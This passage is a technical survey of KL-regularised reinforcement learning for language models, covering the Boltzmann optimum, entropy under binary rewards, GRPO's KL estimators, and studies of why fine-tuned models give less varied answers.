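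The algebra is the same for whole answers. In the example's reference model, e^H is about 3.1 and the threshold is 0.32, so promoting B, C or D raises the entropy and only promoting A lowers it. At β = 0.5, D has a probability of 0.42, which is above the new threshold of 0.29, so promoting it further lowers the entropy. Wang and colleagues use their result to explain why entropy drops quickly when training keeps rewarding safe answers that the model already gives often.

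Since log π_λ equals log π_ref + λr minus a constant, the rate of change of entropy can also be written more simply as −Cov(log π_λ, r). *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a version of this formula for one training step at a single token, where 1/β sets the step size.

The evidence is mixed on how well such formulas describe real training. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, trained language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on verifiable rewards. They recorded how the models' raw token scores changed between saved checkpoints, then used the covariance between those changes and the log probabilities to predict the change in entropy. The predictions had the right sign in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 12.7%. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between the covariance and the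 measured change in entropy.

The two findings are compatible. Yu and colleagues used the actual changes in the scores, whereas *Revisiting Entropy* used the advantage, which can replace those changes only under an idealised optimiser. *Revisiting Entropy* hypothesises that this mismatch explains the weak correlations. The covariance rule is reliable if we know how the scores changed, but in real training the rewards alone don't determine those changes.

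### Comparing two outputs

Entropy summarises the whole distribution. To see which outputs survive, one can compare them in pairs. The logarithm of the ratio between two outputs' probabilities is

log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to examine whether the target distribution itself is varied, apart from any errors in training.

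If the two rewards are equal, the last term is zero, so β has no effect and the two answers keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model. For example, if the reference model writes one correct solution a thousand times as often as another, so does the target, however weak the penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that better exploration would not change this ratio, because it is a property of the optimum.

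Whether this counts as mode collapse depends on the standard. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal only if every high-reward output has a high probability, so a thousand-to-one split does not qualify. But the imbalance comes from the reference model, not the tilt. Keeping the proportions is sensible if the reference model gives one solution more probability because it is clearer, but there is less reason to keep them if they only reflect habits in the training text.

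Unequal rewards have a much stronger effect. Suppose that two outputs are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1.

| β | How many times likelier the better output becomes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10^43 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that strength, a reward difference of only 0.0007 doubles the reference model's odds in favor of the higher-reward answer. With a learned reward model, the target distribution can therefore give almost no probability to an answer that a person would consider just as good as the highest-scoring one.

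In most comparisons, both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ. Suppose y₂ has the higher reward but is rarer under the reference model. The two are equally likely when the log ratio is zero, which happens at

β = [r(y₂) − r(y₁)] / [log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)]

The numerator is the reward advantage of y₂, and the denominator is how much rarer y₂ is, in nats. The target favours the more common output when β is above this value and the higher-reward output when β is below it. If the higher-reward output is also the more common one, the target favours it at every β.

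GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula on a small problem with two groups of good outputs. One had a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of about −4.05 under the reference model, and the other had a reward of 1 and a log probability of about −5.95. The formula predicts that the preferred group changes at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.13. In their simulations, it changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

In the running example, the answers change rank several times as β falls. A is the most likely answer until β reaches 1.96, where B overtakes it. D passes C at 0.91, A at 0.87 and B at 0.56. B and C never swap because they have the same reward.

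For long texts, the range of β in which two outputs both remain likely can be very narrow. If one answer is e^{50} times less likely than another under the reference model but scores 0.1 higher, the two become equally likely at β = 0.002. At β = 0.01 the higher-scoring answer is still e^{40} times less likely, and at β = 0.001 it is e^{50} times more likely. Their probabilities are within a factor of ten only when β is between about 0.0019 and 0.0021. Adjusting β therefore mostly determines which answer is more likely, and is a poor way to keep both likely.

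### Correct-or-incorrect rewards

When the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for any other, the sums simplify enough to give exact formulas. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works them out in terms of the base pass rate, the probability that an output of the reference model is correct. Call it a. Then Z = 1 − a + a e^{1/β}, and the pass rate of the target is

μ = a e^{1/β} / (1 − a + a e^{1/β})

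In terms of odds, this becomes

μ/(1 − μ) = e^{1/β} · a/(1 − a)

The tilt multiplies the odds of a correct output by e^{1/β}. One can then solve for the penalty strength that gives a chosen pass rate:

β = 1 / ( log[μ/(1 − μ)] − log[a/(1 − a)] )

The KL cost of reaching that pass rate is

KL(π*‖π_ref) = μ log(μ/a) + (1 − μ) log[(1 − μ)/(1 − a)]

This is the divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability μ and one with probability a. It depends only on μ and a because the tilt doesn't change the relative probabilities among the correct outputs or among the incorrect ones.

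| Base pass rate | β for a 90% pass rate | KL cost at 90% (nats) | KL cost as β → 0 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.110 | 5.89 | 6.91 |
| 10% | 0.228 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 0.455 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

A base model that already passes 90% of the time needs no fine-tuning to meet this goal, so the corresponding β is infinite. Dymetman concludes that β is hard to interpret on its own. Two experiments with the same β but different base models have different target pass rates, so comparing them mixes the effect of the penalty with the strength of the base model. Dymetman suggests choosing the target pass rate first, estimating the base pass rate by checking a batch of the base model's outputs, and then computing β from the two rates.

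The same difficulty arises within a single training run because some prompts are harder than others. At β = 0.5, the odds of passing rise by a factor of 7.4 on every prompt. This raises a base pass rate of 50% to 88% and 10% to 45%, but 1% to only 7%. Setting a separate β for each prompt would make the final pass rates more even, but it requires estimating each base pass rate, which takes thousands of samples for a prompt that the model solves once in a thousand attempts.

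At β = 0.001 these differences nearly disappear. The odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of e^{1000}, so a sample from the target is almost certain to be correct even on a prompt that the reference model solves once in a million attempts.

Entropy also takes a simple form with a correct-or-incorrect reward. Yu and colleagues split the entropy of complete outputs into three parts:

H(π) = h(μ) + μ H_correct + (1 − μ) H_incorrect

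Here h(μ) = −μ log μ − (1 − μ) log(1 − μ) is the uncertainty about whether the output passes, and H_correct and H_incorrect are the entropies within each group. Under the Boltzmann target, changing β does not change the proportions within each group, so H_correct and H_incorrect stay fixed and β affects the total entropy only through μ.

Suppose a prompt has a base pass rate of 10%, and its correct outputs have an entropy of 2 nats and its incorrect ones 5 nats. The reference model's total entropy is then 5.0 nats. The target's total entropy is 2.6 nats at a pass rate of 90%, and it approaches 2 nats as β goes to zero. This is a drop of 3 nats, even though the entropy among correct outputs stays the same. If correct outputs were more varied than incorrect ones, the total could rise instead.

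Only experiments can show which case is typical. Yu and colleagues compared correct and incorrect outputs at 12 model checkpoints, and the incorrect outputs had higher average entropy per token at every checkpoint. Training software usually reports this per-token average, which differs from the entropy of complete outputs, partly because it averages out differences in length. Still, the result suggests that successful training should often lower entropy. A drop on its own is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost correct solutions.

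### The filtered model as the limit of a weak penalty

When the reward only marks outputs as correct or incorrect, the probability of each incorrect output goes to zero as β goes to zero, and the probability of each correct output y goes to π_ref(y)/a, where a is the probability that the reference model produces a correct output. The limit is the filtered model, the reference model conditioned on the output being correct. Sampling from the reference model and discarding every incorrect output gives the same distribution.

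The filtered model's divergence from the reference model is −log a, where a is the base pass rate. This is finite, even though the divergence added per unit of pass rate gained, 1/β, grows without limit as β approaches zero. The total divergence is 0.69 nats for a base pass rate of 50% and 13.8 nats for one in a million.

No other distribution that is always correct stays as close to the reference model. Dymetman shows this by writing the divergence of any such distribution q as

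KL(q‖π_ref) = KL(q‖filtered model) − log a

The first term on the right is zero only if q is the filtered model. In the earlier example about prime numbers, the filtered model answers 11 two-thirds of the time and 13 one-third of the time. Always answering 11 raises the first term from zero to 0.41 nats.

How close the target is to this limit depends on the direction of the KL divergence. The forward divergence, KL(filtered model‖π*), equals −log μ, which is 0.11 nats at a pass rate of 90% and goes to zero as β does. The reverse divergence, KL(π*‖filtered model), is infinite for every positive β, because π* gives incorrect outputs some probability and the filtered model gives them none.

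Other rewards behave similarly as the penalty goes to zero. If the reward has a maximum, the target approaches the reference model restricted to the outputs that attain it. In the four-answer example, only D does, so the limiting distribution puts all its probability on D. It has zero entropy and a KL divergence from the reference model of −log 0.05 ≈ 3.00 nats. A learned reward model will usually give a single output the top score, so only that output remains in the limit. A correct-or-incorrect check gives every correct output the same top reward, so they all remain.

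Setting β to zero is different from letting it approach zero, because with no penalty every policy that is always correct scores equally well. The filtered model scores highest among these policies under any positive penalty, however small, but its lead shrinks in proportion to β. Its lead over always answering 11 is 0.41β, which is only 0.0004 points of reward at β = 0.001. Dymetman argues that real training with a weak penalty tends to concentrate on a few correct outputs instead of reaching the filtered model.

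## Does training reach the Boltzmann distribution?

The formula for π* gives the policy that maximises the penalised objective, but a training run may not find that policy. A run changes a network's parameters in many small steps, and it may stop early, follow the wrong gradient or use a network that cannot represent π*. Under ideal conditions, training converges to π* and passes through Boltzmann distributions at higher temperatures on the way.

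### The gradient points towards π*

Write π_θ for a policy with parameters θ. The identity from the derivation without calculus, J(π_θ) = β log Z − β KL(π_θ‖π*), has only one term that depends on θ. Differentiating gives

∇J = −β ∇KL(π_θ‖π*)

Every small step that raises the objective therefore lowers the reverse KL divergence from the target by a proportional amount, as GX-Chen and colleagues also show.

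Training software can follow this gradient without knowing Z, because the gradient also equals

∇J = E[ (r(y) − β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y))) ∇log π_θ(y) ]

where the average runs over answers from the current policy. The factor in front of ∇log π_θ(y) is the net reward from the Lagrange derivation. The software samples answers, computes their net rewards, and makes answers with a high net reward more probable relative to the rest. At π* all answers have the same net reward, so nothing changes on average.

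The gradient can also become tiny far from π*. If a policy gives nearly all its probability to one answer, almost every sample is that answer, so training has almost no other answers to compare it with.

### The path that ideal training follows

Tan and Hong solve an idealised case exactly. The policy can be any distribution, the averages are exact, the steps are infinitely small, and training follows the natural gradient. Step size is measured by how much the probabilities change, rather than by how far the parameters move as with an ordinary gradient, so the path doesn't depend on how the network encodes the probabilities.

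Let u(y) = log(π_t(y)/π_ref(y)) be the log of the factor by which training has changed the probability of answer y at time t. Under the natural gradient,

du(y)/dt = r(y) − β u(y) − c

where c is the current average net reward, the same for every answer. The reward pushes u(y) at a constant rate, and the penalty pulls it back in proportion to how far it has moved. Training starts from the reference model, where u is zero, and the solution is

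π_t(y) = π_ref(y) exp(λ(t) r(y)) / Z_t, where λ(t) = (1 − e^{−βt})/β

The policy is a Boltzmann distribution at every moment, with an inverse temperature that rises from 0 towards 1/β. Stopping at time t gives exactly the policy that would be optimal under a stronger penalty, β/(1 − e^{−βt}), so stopping early has the same effect as raising the temperature.

For the four-answer example with β = 0.5, the path looks like this.

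| Training time t | λ(t) | Penalty strength with the same optimum | Mean reward | Shortfall in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – (reference model) | 0.55 | 0.390 |
| 0.58 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.228 |
| 1.39 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.102 |
| 5 | 1.84 | 0.54 | 1.28 | 0.003 |
| ∞ | 2 | 0.5 | 1.34 | 0 |

The inverse temperature λ(t) gets halfway to its final value at t = (log 2)/β, which is 1.4 for β = 0.5 and 693 for β = 0.001. While t is much smaller than 1/β, λ(t) is close to t, so the temperature depends on the length of training and hardly at all on β. For example, two runs with β = 0.01 and β = 0.001 that both stop at t = 10 reach λ = 9.5 and λ = 9.95, so they end with nearly the same policy although their targets are very different.

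Before training reaches the target, the ratios can be far smaller than the extreme ones in the previous section. At t = 10 on the path towards the target for β = 0.001, a reward lead of 0.1 makes an answer only 2.7 times as likely, compared with 2.7 × 10^43 times at the target.

The solution also gives a convergence rate. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, their variance is at most 1/4, so the shortfall in the objective at time t is at most e^{−2βt}/(8β). The bound shrinks exponentially, but slowly when β is small. It requires all the ideal conditions, especially exact averages over every possible answer, which no one can compute for a language model.

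Without a penalty, λ(t) = t, so the inverse temperature grows without bound. With a correct-or-incorrect reward, the policy then approaches the filtered model. This limit depends on the starting point and the training path, because the objective alone doesn't determine it. If the base pass rate is 10%, the policy reaches a pass rate of 99.9% at t ≈ 9.1.

In the idealised learner of Sinha and colleagues, the log ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate p_i a_i − p_j a_j under the ordinary gradient. Under the natural gradient, the rate is a_i − a_j, which is zero when the rewards are equal. The prime-number policy would therefore keep answering 11 twice as often as 13 under the natural gradient, while the ordinary gradient would widen the gap.

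Adding the penalty to the ordinary gradient pulls the policy back towards the two-to-one ratio, but the strength of this pull is proportional to β. Again, π* is the only resting point at which every answer keeps some probability, though the policies along the way are generally not Boltzmann distributions. Practical optimisers such as Adam follow neither path exactly. The link between stopping time and temperature is therefore only a guide to real training, and it is least reliable for predicting how probability divides among equally good answers.

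### The remaining gap when answers are right or wrong

With a verifiable reward, one can express the distance still to go through pass rates alone. Tan and Hong prove that, along the natural-gradient path,

KL(π*‖π_t) = μ* log(μ*/μ_t) + (1 − μ*) log[(1 − μ*)/(1 − μ_t)]

where μ_t is the current pass rate and μ* is the target's. The right-hand side is the same two-coin divergence that gave the KL cost of a pass rate, and it appears here for the same reason. The equation also holds with the two distributions swapped, which is the direction that determines the shortfall in the objective.

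With a base pass rate of 10% and β = 0.228, the target pass rate is 90%. When the policy reaches 50%, KL(target‖policy) is 0.37 nats and KL(policy‖target) is 0.51 nats. Multiplying 0.51 by β gives a shortfall of 0.12 points of reward.

Away from the path, the pass rate tells only part of the story. For any policy π with pass rate μ,

KL(π‖π*) = (coin divergence from μ to μ*) + μ KL_correct + (1 − μ) KL_incorrect

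where KL_correct and KL_incorrect compare the policy with the target inside each group. A policy that always answers 11 has a perfect pass rate. At β = 0.1 its coin divergence from the target is almost zero, yet it is 0.41 nats from the target because it never answers 13. A high pass rate is therefore no evidence that training has reached π*.

Tan and Hong also use their result to explain Cui and colleagues' observation that accuracy rises predictably as entropy falls. This explanation is weaker because the derivation assumes a target pass rate of exactly 1, where one of the terms in its approximation is infinite.

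### When the KL estimate gives the wrong gradient

Training software estimates the KL divergence from sampled answers. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) examines why an estimate can be correct on average and still push the policy in the wrong direction.

For a sampled token, let ρ be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Two common estimators are

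K1 = −log ρ and K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

Both estimators have the right average, because ρ averages 1 over tokens sampled from the policy. K3 usually varies less between samples.

A change in the parameters affects the average KL estimate in two ways, by changing the estimate for each token and by changing how often the policy produces that token. The correct gradient generally needs both effects, but software that adds the estimate to the loss usually includes only the change in the estimate. Software that subtracts the estimate from the reward as a fixed number includes only the change in how often each token appears.

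The case of a single token shows what each choice does.

| Estimator and placement | What the penalty gradient follows | Training on language models |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | KL(policy‖reference), as intended | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Nothing on average, only noise | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | KL(policy‖reference) − KL(reference‖policy) | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | KL(reference‖policy) | Stable |

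When K3 is in the loss, its gradient for a sampled token averages to −E[ρ ∇log π_θ]. Since ρ times the policy's probability is the reference probability, this equals −Σ π_ref ∇log π_θ, the gradient of the forward divergence KL(reference‖policy). When K3 is in the reward, the same term enters with the opposite sign, so training is rewarded for increasing the forward divergence, which grows without bound as the policy's probability for a token approaches zero. This may help explain the collapse, which Shah and colleagues attribute to high bias and variance.

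The last column of the table comes from experiments by Shah and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics problems. They used four penalty strengths from 0.05 to 1 and sampled five answers per prompt. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every strength. With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at three of the four strengths.

Of the two stable choices, K1 in the reward performed better than K3 in the loss at β = 0.05. For Qwen, the average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions.

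These results favour the correct gradient, but they measure accuracy, not distance from π*. In both stable set-ups, a weaker penalty also gave higher accuracy, so a more accurate policy is not necessarily closer to the target for its β.

### What GRPO converges to

The estimator matters because group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a very popular algorithm, uses K3 in the loss. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer relative to the group. Dymetman describes GRPO as optimising exactly the penalised objective. Its designers intended that objective, but Shah and colleagues show that the usual implementation follows a different gradient, and GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that GRPO may have ended up with the forward divergence by accident.

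A forward penalty on whole answers leads to a different optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues derive it as

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the four-answer example at β = 1, Λ is about 2.135, and the two penalties compare as follows.

| Penalty | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(policy‖reference), which gives π* | 0.239 | 0.390 | 0.195 | 0.177 |
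| KL(reference‖policy) | 0.234 | 0.264 | 0.132 | 0.370 |

The forward penalty gives D, the rare answer with the highest reward, twice the probability. B and C have equal rewards, and their probabilities stay in a two-to-one ratio in both rows.

With a correct-or-incorrect reward, the optimum is still a Boltzmann distribution but at a different temperature, because the base probabilities of all correct answers are multiplied by one factor and those of all incorrect answers by another. For a base pass rate of 50% and β = 0.5, the pass rate is 81% instead of 88%. GRPO applies its penalty token by token along answers sampled from the policy, so for long answers the distribution it converges to may not match this formula.

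Standard GRPO also divides each relative score by the standard deviation σ of the rewards in the group. This multiplies the pull of the reward by 1/σ and leaves the penalty alone. Suppose that the groups are very large and the penalty has the correct gradient. Training can then come to rest only at a policy that satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/(βσ))

where σ is the standard deviation under that same policy. The result is still a Boltzmann distribution, but with an effective penalty strength of βσ, which differs from prompt to prompt.

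For a correct-or-incorrect reward with pass rate μ, σ equals √(μ(1 − μ)), which shrinks to zero as the pass rate approaches 1, so the penalty weakens relative to the reward. With a base pass rate of 50% and any β below about 1.5, no pass rate below 100% satisfies the condition, and the policy moves toward the filtered model. Without the division by σ, training at β = 0.455 would stop at a pass rate of 90%. Actual runs stop short of the filtered model because real groups are small, and a group in which every answer is correct produces no reward signal.

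### Training without a fixed penalty

Dymetman notes that some recent work on reasoning models drops the KL penalty on the grounds that it is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Without the penalty, a training run has no finite-temperature π* to reach. If the run follows the ideal path even roughly, its temperature depends on when developers stop it.

A penalty can still help in practice. In asynchronous training, a model learns from answers that an older version of itself wrote, which saves time. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 this way on the Countdown puzzle task with β = 0.005. Runs with no penalty became unstable, while adding either K1 to the reward or K3 to the loss kept training stable. None of the estimator set-ups they tested has the correct gradient for whole answers in this setting, so the penalty stabilised training without exactly defining the target.

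They add that developers can close the gap between runs with and without a penalty by regularly replacing the reference model with the current policy. If the policy has reached inverse temperature λ relative to the original model when it becomes the new reference, the next target has inverse temperature λ + 1/β relative to the original model. Repeated replacements therefore keep lowering the target's temperature, even though β never changes.

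### Can a token-by-token model represent π*?

Any distribution over texts is a product of next-token probabilities, so writing one token at a time doesn't rule out π* in principle, but the probabilities π* requires are hard to compute. A model must multiply the reference probability of each possible next token by the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference model might continue from there, and then renormalise. With a verifiable reward and a weak penalty, this requires computing at every step how likely the reference model is to reach a correct answer after each possible next token.

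Dymetman cites results by Lin and colleagues showing that, for some ordinary language models and simple checks, no model of the same token-by-token kind matches the filtered model. Researchers suspect that even checking whether one word is present can make a match impossible.

Dymetman calls the resulting distance from the target the misspecification gap and distinguishes it from the optimisation gap, which arises when training fails to find the best policy the network can represent. A tiny example shows both gaps.

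Each output is a sequence of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which is true of 9 of them. In the base model, the last token can depend on both earlier tokens, and about 35% of samples are correct. The policy is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it, so the last token can't depend directly on the first, which it has to match.

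Because the example is so small, Dymetman could compute every gradient exactly. After 8,000 training steps at each penalty strength, the policies looked like this:

| λ = 1/β | Entropy (nats) | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000: 37%, the rest spread over many sequences |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000: 63%, 111: 20%, 222: 14% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000: 97%, 020: 1.7%, 010: 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000: 99.6% |

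The policy's entropy starts at about 3.1 nats near the base model, compared with about 2.0 nats for the filtered model. At the weakest penalty, the policy is almost always correct, but it puts nearly all its probability on one of the nine correct sequences. Across eight random base models, the average pass rate at λ = 50 was 99.6% and the average entropy was 0.23 nats.

The bigram family contains policies much closer to the filtered model than the collapsed policy is. Dymetman found one by minimising the forward divergence KL(filtered model‖policy), which came to 1.02 nats, compared with about 6.3 for the collapsed policy. Another bigram policy had a total variation distance of 0.37 from the filtered model, compared with about 0.67 for the collapsed policy. (Total variation is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any set of outputs.) But the policy that minimises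 forward divergence passes the check only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model, so someone who needs correct sequences would prefer the collapsed policy.

Dymetman presents the example mainly as a case of misspecification, but misspecification explains only part of the collapse. Once a bigram policy has chosen the middle token, its choice of the last token can't depend on the first. A policy that is always correct can therefore allow only one sequence for each middle token, or three at most, so misspecification forces it to drop at least six of the nine.

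A bigram policy does not have to drop two more sequences, because it can produce 000, 111 and 222 in any proportions. Keeping all three in the base model's proportions gives the same perfect pass rate as always producing 000 but a smaller KL divergence from the base model, so it scores higher on the penalised objective at every β. The final collapse onto one sequence is therefore an optimisation gap.

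Another of Dymetman's experiments supports this reading. Even when the policy could condition on both earlier tokens, and so could represent the filtered model exactly, it still collapsed when trained with a weak penalty. Early in training, the strong pull towards a higher pass rate moved the policy close to a single sequence, where the gradient is tiny. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate penalty greatly reduced the collapse. This suggests that developers could weaken the penalty gradually instead of starting with a very small β.

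### Direct tests of the formula

To check whether a trained model has reached the Boltzmann distribution, one can plot log(π/π_ref) against the reward for answers to the same prompt. If it has, the points should fall on a straight line with slope 1/β. If training followed the ideal path but stopped early, they should fall on a straight line with the smaller slope λ(t).

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, ran a close equivalent of this test while studying how hints sway a model's answers. They trained a small transformer on 800 synthetic questions, each with four possible answers. Then, with β = 0.6, they gave it a reward of 1 for choosing the answer named in a hint, whether or not that answer was correct. The formula predicts that the odds of the hinted answer grow by a factor of e^{1/0.6}, about 5.3, and that the ratios between the other three answers'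 probabilities stay the same.

The model's outputs were short enough to list all 1,024 of them, so Guo and colleagues could measure the distance from π* exactly. Over 5,000 updates, the average KL(policy‖π*) fell from 0.216 to 0.030 nats. Multiplying the odds of the hinted answer by a suitable factor for each case, while keeping the proportions among the other answers fixed, accounted for about 97% of the change in the answer distribution. The change had the predicted form and most of the predicted size. They chose this checkpoint because its behaviour resembled that of larger models, so 0.030 nats is not the limit of what training could reach.

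The conditions were also unusually favourable. Training used exact expected rewards, the penalty was fairly strong, and the outputs were only five tokens long. Even so, the reward training substantially changed the model's answers to the same questions without hints. Those prompts were not used in the reward training, but the model answers them with the same parameters.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in three language models with 2 to 3 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM families. Raising the odds of the hinted answer, while keeping the other answers' relative probabilities fixed, removed 95% to 99% of the KL divergence between answers with and without a hint. This result compares two prompts given to the same finished model, not a policy with its reference model, so it can't show that training produced a Boltzmann distribution. They didn't have the checkpoints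 needed to compare a policy with its reference model.

GX-Chen and colleagues found that training matched the formula in a small simulation but not in a test on a real language model. In the simulation, two groups of good answers had equal rewards, and training preserved the ratio between them. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for each. Because the rewards are equal, the target distribution keeps the reference model's ratio between the two numbers at every β. However, all but one of the runs with the ordinary objective ended up producing only one number.

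Most of these runs settled on 1, which the reference model already preferred. A reference model that very strongly favored 1 could make that outcome look like the target distribution, but the formula cannot explain any run that settled on 2.

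## Why do fine-tuned language models give less varied answers?

Fine-tuned language models tend to repeat themselves more than their base models do when people ask them the same thing many times. The collapse onto one number in the experiment with 1 and 2 is a small example. The Boltzmann formula predicts part of this loss of variety. Other parts come from how training works, what judges reward, and stages of training that use no reward.

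### Measurements of lost variety

Early evidence came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from a model of people's choices. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that this training made a language model's answers more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, looked for the stage at which the variety disappears. They used Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage of training. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks from each of 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters. To measure variety, they used a separate network to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated the average distance between these lists.

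The checkpoints belong to three model lines. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
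| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. This stage has no reward and no KL penalty, so the Boltzmann formula doesn't apply to it. The choice of examples seems to matter a lot. Two teacher models wrote all the examples for Think. The Instruct line started from the Think model, which had already lost variety, and regained a median of 40% of the lost variety by training on examples from a wider range of sources.

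The early stages still matter for the formula because the reference model in reinforcement learning has often already been through them. If the reference model gives a narrow range of answers, the target distribution starts out narrow too. However, Olmo's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, so the last stage in the table doesn't test the penalised objective.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning alone removed 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On story writing, the base model's 16 answers were equivalent to about 6.9 distinct ones, compared with about 2.6 for the final Think and Instruct models. A judge model still preferred the stories from these fine-tuned models to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety on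 this task, and the judge preferred their stories only about half of the time.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues measured only correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, so most of the drop came from the removal of wrong answers. A Boltzmann target with a correct-or-incorrect reward would also remove wrong answers. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, 83% of the drop remained.

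### One attempt or many

Variety has a practical use in mathematics and programming, where a model can try a problem several times and a checker can pick out a correct attempt. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

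With so many attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the GSM8K problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They saw the same crossover on programming tasks, where guessing rarely passes all the tests.

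Training can raise a model's average success rate with one attempt while lowering it with many. Suppose the base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 80% and 0.1%. The average pass@1 rises from 16% to 40%, but the average pass@128 falls from 96% to 56%, because the trained model rarely solves the second problem, even in 128 attempts.

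The Boltzmann target would not produce this trade-off. With a verifiable reward, it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^{1/β} on every prompt, so no pass rate falls, and neither does pass@k for any k. The crossover therefore points to another cause. Training may have missed the target on some prompts, or what the model learned on the training problems may have transferred poorly to the benchmark problems. Yue and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even likelier, so their tests did not draw from the policies exactly as trained.

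Pass@k is also an indirect measure of variety, because a model that gives the same correct solution every time scores 100% at every k. The crossover shows that trained models can no longer solve some problems they could solve before training, which is different from giving fewer distinct solutions to each problem.

Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model more reliable without teaching it to reason in ways the base model could not. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute the inference in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs, or passes, through a set of mathematics problems. Between epochs 5 and 20, the average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

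Chen and colleagues attribute this to overtraining. A problem that the model solves in one attempt out of eight already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 1, so more training on it cannot raise that number, but it can still concentrate the model on the solutions it samples most. They found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

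This training experiment is better evidence than the arithmetic, because a problem solved once in eight attempts may have a true success rate well below one in eight. A problem with a success rate of 0.5% will occasionally be solved in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 72%, which leaves room for improvement. The experiment shows that the total can fall even when the model gains new abilities, and that the fall depends on how long the model is trained and on which problems.

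### Is the target itself concentrated?

GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the objective. In their view, its optimal policy often has little variety, so a model that loses variety may simply have solved the problem developers set.

With a learned reward model and a weak penalty, the log-ratio formula implies a target distribution concentrated on very few answers, because a tiny lead in reward becomes an enormous lead in probability. Trained models may not get close to that target. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward model, then counted how many of ten answers to a prompt were distinct in content. The base model averaged 4.01. The average was 3.96 after training with GRPO and 3.88 after training with RLOO, a similar algorithm. Both changes are well within the margin of error. A second measure, based on distances in meaning, fell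 by about an eighth. A policy concentrated on a single text would have given one distinct answer, so these models were far from that kind of collapse.

When rewards are equal, as in the experiment with 1 and 2, the target is concentrated only if the reference model is concentrated too. GX-Chen and colleagues ran that experiment with values of β from 0.001 to 0.03 and several random seeds. Most runs reached a reward of nearly 1.

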